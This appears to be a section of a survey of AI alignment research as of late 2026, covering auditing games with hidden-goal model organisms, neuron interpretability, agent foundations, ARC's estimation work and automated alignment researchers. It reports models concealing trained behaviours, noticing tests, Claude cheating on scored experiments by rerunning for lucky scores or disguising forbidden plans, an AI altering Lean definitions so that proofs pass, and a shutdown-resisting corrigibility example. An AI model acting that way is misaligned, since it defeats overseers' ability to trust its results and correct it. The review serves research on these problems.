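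The example doesn't count entirely against sparse autoencoders either. According to Google DeepMind, a pattern from a single pair of sentences worked best. But the autoencoder had revealed which patterns grew stronger during training, and one of them, labelled "fake or suspicious content", had some of the strongest effects in longer audits. The underlying problem has continued. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, though this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

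### Auditing games

Researchers cannot check exactly how well the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked, because nobody knows the full truth about the model. They can avoid this problem by using a model organism, which is a model with a deliberately planted flaw for others to find. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal and gave four teams that did not know the goal a few days to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. Google DeepMind regards such exercises as a direct test of understanding, but notes that a small part of the training data in this one consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

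*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a shared test. The researchers chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. They trained models to have each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator had 16 runs per model with each tool, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

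| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a pattern meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and many answers with chosen opening words | 51.6% |
| Chat and many messages the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat and many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

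The three best tools did not use the network's internal activity. A helper model wrote many varied prompts for each of them, and without these prompts they were no better than ordinary chat. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Tools that looked inside the network helped somewhat on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.

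The AI investigator was part of the problem. Some tools produced good evidence, but the investigator used them too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into the right guess. The tools might therefore rank differently with a stronger investigator.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, but gave much smaller gains on models trained on conversations. Those gains largely disappeared when the models had the stronger training against confessing. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training may resemble neither kind of planted behaviour. AuditBench lets researchers compare tools quickly, but they can't yet tell which of its models best represent real ones.

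### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month as Google DeepMind's announcement, Gao (2025) compared practical methods to debugging a program by having it print messages. Each message gives a little information and may mislead, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, also expects future AI to differ from today's, and developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

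Gao thinks that ambitious researchers can get good feedback too. They can replace a feature's real activity with the activity its description predicts and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also disable everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. The Alignment Research Center's work on estimating a network's outputs from its structure is similar in spirit. Every current method scores zero on the strictest measures Gao can devise, so methods can improve a lot before gaming those measures becomes a concern.

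Researchers have made progress on weaker measures. In 2022, explaining how a small language model completed a sentence with the right name took more than two dozen attention heads, components with 64 channels each. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the group trained its models from scratch to have few connections, and explaining an existing model may be much harder.

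One commenter on Gao's post objected that a person can't hold in their head everything an AI has learned. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Networks also compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes experiments hard to interpret. The commenter still wanted some people to pursue the ambitious programme, because it may be more likely to help with very different future systems.

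Another objection to the pragmatic approach is that researchers may pursue task scores instead of the understanding those scores were supposed to measure. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Google DeepMind replies that a task can test understanding directly, for example by having researchers predict how a small change to a prompt will alter the model's behaviour. It concedes that undirected research might produce the most important discoveries and wants some people to do it, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer it.

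The Sonnet 4.5 experiment partly supports the critics. It began when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating a scenario as real. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but of little help during the research. If the team had aimed for the highest rate of misbehaviour, it could easily have found a pattern that simply made the model worse. But Lindsey's team had unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so other researchers may need more guidance from proxy tasks.

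Circuit tracing is further evidence that open-ended work can pay off. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how a Claude model wrote rhyming couplets and found that it had picked a candidate for the final word before starting the second line. When they suppressed that word, the model ended the line with a different rhyme. Their tools were closely related to sparse autoencoders and left much of the network unexplained.

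### A second look at neurons

In late 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the premise behind sparse autoencoders. It argues that individual neurons are mostly understandable and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. That evidence included a circuit Cammarata found with Chris Olah in 2019, in which an image network seemed to store information about cars in neurons that detected dogs. The two researchers assumed that later neurons recovered the information, but none did.

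In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable. With better tools, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many neurons look confusing because their jobs spread during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

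Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

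*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested neuron descriptions more directly in another Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a second AI could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. When the researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with predicted ones, they recovered 73% of the performance that could be restored. This test is close to Gao's first measure, but it replaces one neuron at a time, and errors could build up if many were replaced together.

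An accuracy of 95% is also less impressive for rare events. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and its description is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Then the neuron will fire in only about 2% of the passages where the description predicts it will.

Even if researchers understood each neuron, there may be too many to follow. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied and increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A person could read descriptions of a few of these neurons, but only automated tools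 could trace how all of them interact.

testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that reverse-engineering was partly meant to reveal problems before anyone had seen them. The neuron findings don't yet show that it can. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But the neurons needed no extra training, steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

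### Marks on the checklist

The two current programmes need to be assessed separately because one aims to understand models fully and the other aims to find a model's hidden flaws before people rely on it.

| Item | Sparse autoencoders, early 2024 | Full reverse-engineering, December 2026 | Auditing, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Validity of the proxy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
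| Tractability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared tests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Funding | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Lowest mark | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Reverse-engineering scores lower on feedback than autoencoders did in 2024 because researchers now know that their methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Its tractability has probably improved since the neuron findings, but not enough for a 2, because a large model still needs hundreds of thousands of neurons per token. Both current programmes have the beginnings of a shared test, since inneratom-ai reused Tigges and colleagues' measure and anyone can download the AuditBench models, but neither has regular contests on fresh data. Funding is good at the large AI companies, though outsiders can't study the internals of the strongest models.

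Auditing gets a 1 for validity because its answers are known, but the flaws it looks for are artificial. The zero for reverse-engineering is the easiest score to raise. Researchers could use neuron descriptions to predict how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation, publish the predictions, and then run the model.

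## Agent foundations and other theoretical alignment work

Unlike interpretability researchers, agent foundations researchers can't experiment on the systems that worry them. They rely on definitions and proofs, and their critics doubt that this can work.

### The case for studying agents in general

Systems far more capable than today's may fail in ways that today's do not. A model that can't outwit its developers gives them little practice at controlling one that can. Theorists therefore want concepts as general as Turing's definition of computation.

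In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), John Wentworth argued for this work from Goodhart's law. A very capable AI would optimise a proxy unusually hard, so researchers would need definitions that still hold under that much optimisation. Mutual information is one such definition. If the mutual information between a message and a secret is zero, nobody can learn anything about the secret from the message, however clever they are. Nobody has an equally robust definition of what a user wants, or of an AI that accepts correction.

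*Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, points out that the usual theories of rational choice treat an agent like a video game player, who sits outside the game and whose mind can't be altered by anything in it. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about. It is too small to hold a complete model of that world, it may be able to change its own program, and it may build successors it can't fully predict. The usual theories give little guidance in these cases.

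In *Agent foundations*, Altair argues that more data wouldn't help much either. Physicists observe phenomena and look for the laws behind them, whereas AI researchers already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the training algorithms, and want to work out what will happen. One example is what fraction of powerful agents would seek resources and resist shutdown whatever their final goals.

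### Logical induction

One of the agenda's best-known results concerns a reasoner with too little time to work out everything its beliefs imply. In standard probability theory, anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of every theorem. They could not assign a 10% probability to the claim that the quadrillionth digit of π is a 7, because the axioms determine the digit. Yet 10% is the sensible estimate for someone who hasn't calculated it.

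In 2016 Garrabrant and four colleagues, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, proposed a standard for guesses about whether mathematical claims are true. They treated probabilities as market prices. Each claim has a share that pays 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's current probability for the claim. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process proves one theorem after another.

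A trader is any program that calculates its daily trades reasonably fast (in polynomial time). Let Vₙ(W) be the value of a trader's holdings on day n if W describes which claims are true, where W can be any description that the proofs found by day n do not rule out. The trader exploits the market if Vₙ(W), over all days and all such W, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader exploits its prices.

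This requirement forces prices to converge. If the price of a claim kept moving between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, a trader could repeatedly buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.6, making 0.2 each time without knowing whether the claim was true. Now suppose a simple program lists theorems, and the market keeps pricing each new one at 0.3. A trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect 1 and move on to a newer theorem, gaining 0.7 each time and never being more than 0.3 down. The market must therefore learn to price the program's theorems near 1, and Garrabrant and colleagues showed that it must eventually do so before the proofs arrive.

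They also proved that an algorithm can produce such prices. It combines all possible traders into one fund, limits their budgets, and each day looks for prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the standard requires traders to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. If the fund would buy a share at one price, the algorithm can raise the price until the fund no longer would. For digits of π with no pattern that a fast program could find, the probability the algorithm assigns to a 7 approaches 10%.

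However, the theorem guarantees almost nothing about any particular day. The prices could be nonsense for the first billion days and still meet the standard, because a trader can make only a finite profit in that time. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. The theorem covers only beliefs, so it doesn't show what the reasoner would do, let alone whether it would accept correction. Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the idea from beliefs to choices in 2023, but engineers have not yet been able to use it to make an AI safer.

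### Whether the agenda has stalled

MIRI (2024) says in a strategy update that it made agent foundations its focus in 2013 and shifted to a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that the newer programme "has, at this point, largely failed". The Agent Foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI made no effort to expand it. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities.

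The team left in June 2024. In its newsletter that month, MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had started the team, had become "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results" in time. In a year-end post, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, both at MIRI and elsewhere, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

These statements compare the speed of the research with that of AI progress, and don't imply that the problems are unsolvable or that empirical alignment researchers have done better. Money probably wasn't the main obstacle, since MIRI as a whole spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. A shortage of people may have been. One commenter on MIRI's strategy update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, many of them from similar starting assumptions.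 The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein did without it, and argued that conceptual progress often looks like nothing until it arrives. That is true, but the same argument could have been used to defend the mathematical work on vortex atoms, which was eventually abandoned.

An employee answering questions about MIRI's (2025) fundraiser called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also said a separate research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. Influence on later discussions is some evidence of progress, but it has the same weakness as a citation count.

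The researchers continued their work elsewhere, with interruptions. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) described losing much of the first half of the year to MIRI's decision, grant applications and job hunting. Wentworth and David Lorell, who were never part of the team, developed the idea of a natural latent, a variable that explains why two sets of observations are related and that anyone could work out from either set alone. For example, a coin's bias is a natural latent for two long series of its flips. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if two agents make the same predictions and each uses a natural latent, the two latents carry nearly the same information. This might help people translate an AI's concepts into their own, but the theorem doesn't show that real networks or human values contain such variables.

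In 2026 Resolution, a large nonprofit that works on alignment theory, formed a new team to work on the agenda. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announces projects on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory, but concedes that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligent AI arrives soon.

By the definition used here, agent foundations has probably stalled on its central aims. MIRI published a paper on corrigibility in 2015, and nobody has yet given a satisfactory definition of a corrigible agent. Some of the field's smaller results have been more successful, because other theorists use them. So few people work in the field that the lack of a solution is only weak evidence that its problems are intractable.

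### The comparison with string theory

A critic who does not work on AI safety wrote a long reply to Altair's post. The critic pointed out that two kinds of general reasoner, people and current AI models, are already available for experiments. If a theory of agents doesn't apply to either, there is little reason to expect it to apply to the first dangerous system. Researchers also can't determine by thought alone how closely real systems resemble the agents in their theories. People behave like agents in some ways but not in others, and a useful theory would have to explain which ways.

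The critic also distrusted the analogy with Turing, because people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and because computation may be unusually easy to define neatly. Another commenter questioned Altair's description of Turing as trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers, since Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure logic.

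A defender of the agenda listed successes of abstract thought, including Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes are a kind of irregular crystal, and added that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic replied that scientists could refine the good ideas and discard the bad ones only because they later tested them.

Altair answered that working without experiments is not the same as ignoring reality. Altair constantly worried about whether the assumptions fit the world, and would look for applications as soon as a theory made strong claims. After more than three years of work, Altair did not yet have such a theory and thought it might take a few more years.

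A different commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, citing Hossenfelder's criticism. String theorists study energies that no experiment can reach, and agent foundations researchers study idealised superintelligent systems. In the commenter's view, both mainly fit their theories to observations rather than use observations to test predictions. Altair called this a misconception and said the aim is to understand agency in general, with a theory that "can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems", and the commenter asked for examples of such predictions.

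Somebody else offered as evidence their earlier prediction that language models would do fairly well, without special training, at a very general prediction task. The task comes from the theory of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible program that could have produced the data. The models apparently do fairly well, but the person called the connection very loose.

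The analogy with string theory is too pessimistic about experiments, because agents of many kinds already exist and researchers can query some of them for a few cents. Agent foundations lacks tests mainly because it lacks a developed theory. That could change within a few years, whereas a collider that could test string theory could not be built that soon. On the other hand, string theorists produced numbers that mathematicians could check and then use, and agent foundations has nothing comparable yet.

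### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is also a theoretical organisation, but it has set up its work so that it can be shown to fail. According to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), ARC's earlier central problem, how to make a model report what it knows, was hard to turn into experiments. For example, a model that predicts a bank's camera footage might know that a burglar has tampered with the camera and still predict that everything will look fine.

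The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes the more specific goal the center adopted in 2025, to estimate a network's average output at least as well as sampling can. Developers might use such estimates to train a model until the probability of a catastrophic output is extremely low. If that probability is one in 10¹⁸, they would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see a single case. But if they know from the network's structure that a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, they can estimate each probability from about a million inputs and multiply the three.

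ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that something like this is always possible. For a network M with weights θ, there should be an estimator G that reads the weights and an explanation π of their structure. The explanation may not be much longer than the weights themselves. In about the time it takes to run the network on 1/ε² inputs, the estimator should achieve

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

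The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. The input has two random parts, c and x, and the estimator has to average over x for whatever c it receives. ARC added c to close a loophole in an earlier version, where the explanation could have contained the answer. With c added, the explanation has no room for the answers to every possible c.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning it may not assume that unexamined cases resemble those it has examined. Suppose a rough argument from the network's structure gives an average output of 0, and the estimator then checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and finds an output of 1 on each. It should raise its estimate only to 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would give an estimate of 1. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants this restriction because a deceptive model could behave well on every input that anyone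 tries. But ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by Michael Winer, acknowledges that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

Even so, the principle has led to a series of problems with checkable answers. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have estimated how often a random direction satisfies a set of random linear inequalities, how often a random logical formula is true, and what a network with random weights outputs on average. They previously had no benchmark for judging whether their methods were good enough, but now they can compare each method with sampling.

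Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, solved the network problem for an important case. Their networks consist of layers of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. If a unit's input has a standard normal distribution, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.06. Wu and colleagues extend the exact calculation layer by layer to approximate whole networks, tracking averages, covariances and a limited number of higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a normal distribution.

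They proved that, for a fixed number of layers of width n, their method needs time proportional to n/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε², so the new method is faster by a factor of about n, ignoring constants. The proof assumes random weights and polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, and it covers only fairly small errors, with ε² at most of order 1/n². Experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of width 256 agreed with the proven result, and in some of them the method matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

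The advantage is larger for rare events, which matter most for safety. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports relative errors sometimes below 30% for events 100 times too rare for a comparable amount of sampling to detect. On real hardware, the method often takes longer than sampling because ARC hasn't optimised the code.

But a network with random weights doesn't do anything useful or dangerous. During training, high-order patterns that the method would ignore can become important. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step is to update the estimate as training changes the network, which ARC expects to be much harder.

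The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also turned the base case into a shared test. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites anyone to estimate the outputs of random networks with eight hidden layers, the depth at which ARC's own methods start to fail. The prizes total at least $100,000, and contestants may use AI as much as they like. ARC warns that contestants could cheat the program that counts their computation. On the contest website, AIcrowd describes trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

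Other parts of the Alignment Research Center's plan are as vague as anything in agent foundations. ARC says it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to turn a network's structure into useful advice for an estimator. It also hopes to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, but nobody has managed to state this as a precise conjecture.

### Resolution's formal proof

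Before anyone trains an AI, Resolution wants more confidence that the AI will be safe than it expects AI companies' empirical programmes to provide. It aims to automate much of the research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that theoretical research has more sources of ground truth than "empirical metric climbing".

Its clearest output so far is a formal version of a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. Roughly, the theorem lets mathematicians replace a shape that has sharp points or crossings with a smooth one. It matters in learning theory because the weights that give a network a low error can form such shapes. For example, take two models, each with weights a and b, whose errors are a² + b² and a²b². The low-error region is a small disc around the origin for the first model and a cross along both axes for the second. When both weights lie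 between −1 and 1, the region with an error below 0.0001 is about 700 times larger for the second model. Differences like this affect which solutions training finds and how well they work on new data.

*Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes how Resolution produced the proof. A researcher worked with AI agents to write a short plan that people could follow and a detailed 112-page one, divided into small steps from the existing literature. A coordinating agent then assigned other agents to work out the mathematics on paper, write it in Lean (a language for computer-checkable proofs), and watch for work that went off course. The process took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 in AI use, and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean.

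Resolution has already used the result to extend other parts of the theory, so the formalisation passes one test of progress. But Hironaka's theorem was more than sixty years old, and the agents followed published arguments. The formalisation also leaves open whether the geometry of low-error regions can help developers prevent dangerous behaviour.

### What AI mathematics changes

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that three of the manuscripts contained a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9%. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in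 Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers have computer-checkable code.

AI systems can also formalise very long proofs. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines, most of them machine-written. Its opening reduction follows the plan of an earlier human project.

In all these cases, people had already stated what they wanted to prove, but agent foundations researchers often have not. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* judged many of the agenda's problems either ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician agreed. One such problem is how to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true. Researchers would first have to decide what properties a good answer should have, then state them in a way that is tractable and still relevant to AI.

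MIRI's 2015 paper on corrigibility shows why this is difficult. Suppose an AI expects 10 units of value if it keeps running and none if somebody presses its shutdown button, so it has a reason to prevent the press. Designers can make the AI indifferent by adding a bonus of 10 for being off. But then it also has no reason to keep the button working, and would let the button break to save a trivial amount of effort. This easy calculation shows that indifference was the wrong definition of corrigibility.

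An AI that proves theorems quickly could help with this kind of work. Researchers could have it check many candidate definitions for unwelcome consequences, so they would get feedback much faster. But it could not prove that a definition fits the systems that companies build.

Computer checking doesn't solve this problem either. Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* warns that Claude Code occasionally changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. Lean would accept the resulting proof, so a person still has to read the definitions.

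Two agent foundations researchers who work together and tried language models almost daily reported in 2026 that the models were most useful for finding known facts. The models could sometimes combine several of these facts into a proof, and they wrote much of the pair's code. When the pair looked for new ideas, the models almost always produced relevant-sounding words that made no sense. The pair were still testing the latest models and had not yet judged them. Resolution's new team joined partly to use AI in its research, but *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* describes the likely benefit as uncertain.

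The benefit of faster proofs depends on how much of theorists' time goes into proving things. If they spend 90% of their time looking for definitions and 10% on proofs, cutting proof time to a hundredth would speed up the whole project by only about 11%. If the shares were reversed, the project would go about nine times as fast. ARC's work on random networks is probably closer to the second case, because its researchers have a precise target. Agent foundations is closer to the first, and its progress is limited by the search for the right definitions.

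### Marks on the checklist

ARC's work on estimation needs separate marks from agent foundations, because its researchers can check their methods directly.

| Item | Agent foundations, December 2026 | ARC's estimation work, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 1 | 2 |
| Validity of the proxy | 0 | 0 |
| Tractability | 1 | 1 |
| Shared tests | 0 | 1 |
| Funding | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 5 |
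| Lowest mark | 0 | 0 |

Agent foundations gets a 1 for feedback because researchers can find errors in proofs quickly but may take years to discover that a definition is wrong. Its 1 for tractability is generous because, although the new team at Resolution can name its next projects and theorists have extended some earlier results, nobody has a clear route from this work to a safe system. Funding recovered in 2026, after a period when experienced researchers had to look for work.

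The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gets a 0 for validity because nobody has shown that methods that work on random networks will help with trained ones. Its tractability score could change soon. Its researchers are looking for simple examples in which they can identify a network's structure and use it to improve an estimate. Winer writes that good examples would be "a huge win" and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

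## Empirical alignment: fast measurement and a moving target

Researchers who train and test existing models get feedback much faster than agent foundations researchers, and can often tell within hours that a fix has failed. It is much harder for them to tell whether a fix that passes the tests will work when the model is deployed.

### The research cycle

A project starts with a misbehaviour, which researchers either find in an existing model or train into one. They measure how often it occurs, change the model's training and measure again. If the rate has fallen, they test the model on cases unlike those they used to develop the fix.

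Suppose a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and a sycophantic model agrees. Researchers can ask the model what the capital is without including the user's opinion, record its answer, and train it to give that answer when the user states an opinion. They can then test the model on new conversations in which the user keeps insisting. A model that had only learned to ignore the words "I think" would fail this test.

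Researchers can check that they are measuring the right thing by using model organisms, which are AI models with flaws the researchers planted themselves. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains that the name refers to fruit flies and other species that are easy to study.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) used three model organisms to check a new measurement of reward-seeking. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader, often a program, scores the attempts. A model trained this way may learn to aim for high scores instead of what its users or developers want. Its behaviour usually won't reveal this, because the actions that score well tend to be the ones users and developers want.

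The team therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of made-up documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style it learned the grader preferred, the model is probably trying to please the grader.

To make the organisms, the team trained copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. An early version of the measurement, in which the documents described only one party's preference, failed to tell the organisms apart. For example, the organism trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. Without the organisms, the team might not have noticed the problem.

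When the documents said that the grader and users wanted different things, each organism followed the one it was trained to please on short programming tasks. The grader-pleasing organism used a style 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted it and users didn't than when the reverse was true. The user-pleasing organism was less consistent and leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did. Preferences instilled with so little training may be shallower than those a model acquires in ordinary training.

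### Automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude run the whole research cycle in Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Claude worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking, social bias and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task). For each one, they chose a small open model with clear room for improvement.

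Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted the trained model for scoring. It then posted its code and results for the other copies to use. The copies tried roughly 150 methods per problem, which would take a person running one experiment a night about five months.

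Each problem had three to five tests, and Claude's score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap it closed on each. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third would score 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average, so Claude had a strong reason to improve on every test. It never saw the test questions, and one additional test per problem was completely hidden from it.

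On the hidden tests, Claude's top method beat the untrained model for all ten problems. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all audits where another AI invented conversations to provoke the misbehaviour. When Claude optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so the variety of tests mattered.

However, scores for following instructions fell for all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions, but each check used only 200 to 300 questions and could miss a drop of about 11 points.

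For comparison, 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the ten problems. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven problems, and Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Claude took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the human researchers. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour paid to each of them.

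The comparison favored Claude, because the people could not see their results and try again. Claude's best score was also the highest of about 150 noisy ones, so luck probably inflated it. But 30 further runs that started from the human ideas did no better than 30 in which Claude chose its own direction. The quality of the first idea seems to matter little when a researcher can test and revise it 150 times.

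A second AI monitor found that Claude cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, Claude reran the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it copied a test's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reported came from the detected cheating, but a more determined cheater might have escaped detection.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the scores, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did.

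Anthropic's earlier study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), is a reason for caution. In it, Claude looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, just as people might one day have to supervise models stronger than themselves. Claude beat human researchers at this, but The Decoder reports that the results did not carry over to production.

The August study covered only misbehaviour that researchers could already measure, because Claude needed a score it could try to improve. An objective test also makes it safer to hand the work to an AI. If people had to judge the results themselves, the AI could mislead them, either by mistake or deliberately. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no test because they are new or rare, and that others may appear only when a model works for days. Trials for the second kind would have to run much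 longer than half an hour.

### Whether safety tests measure safety

In 2024, researchers began to check whether safety tests measured anything beyond general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave a few dozen language models a range of ability tests and combined the results into one capability score per model. They then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models followed the capability ranking. In these examples, a higher safety score always means a safer model:

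| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful help | −0.31 |
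| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, about the same as the correlation between the first three safety tests and capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests largely tracked capability. A company could train a bigger model, score higher on these tests and advertise this as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

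Small choices in scoring can make the difference. Suppose a model says it is sure of its answers with probability c and is right with probability a. A common measure of its error, the Brier score, is then on average

(a − c)² + a(1 − a).

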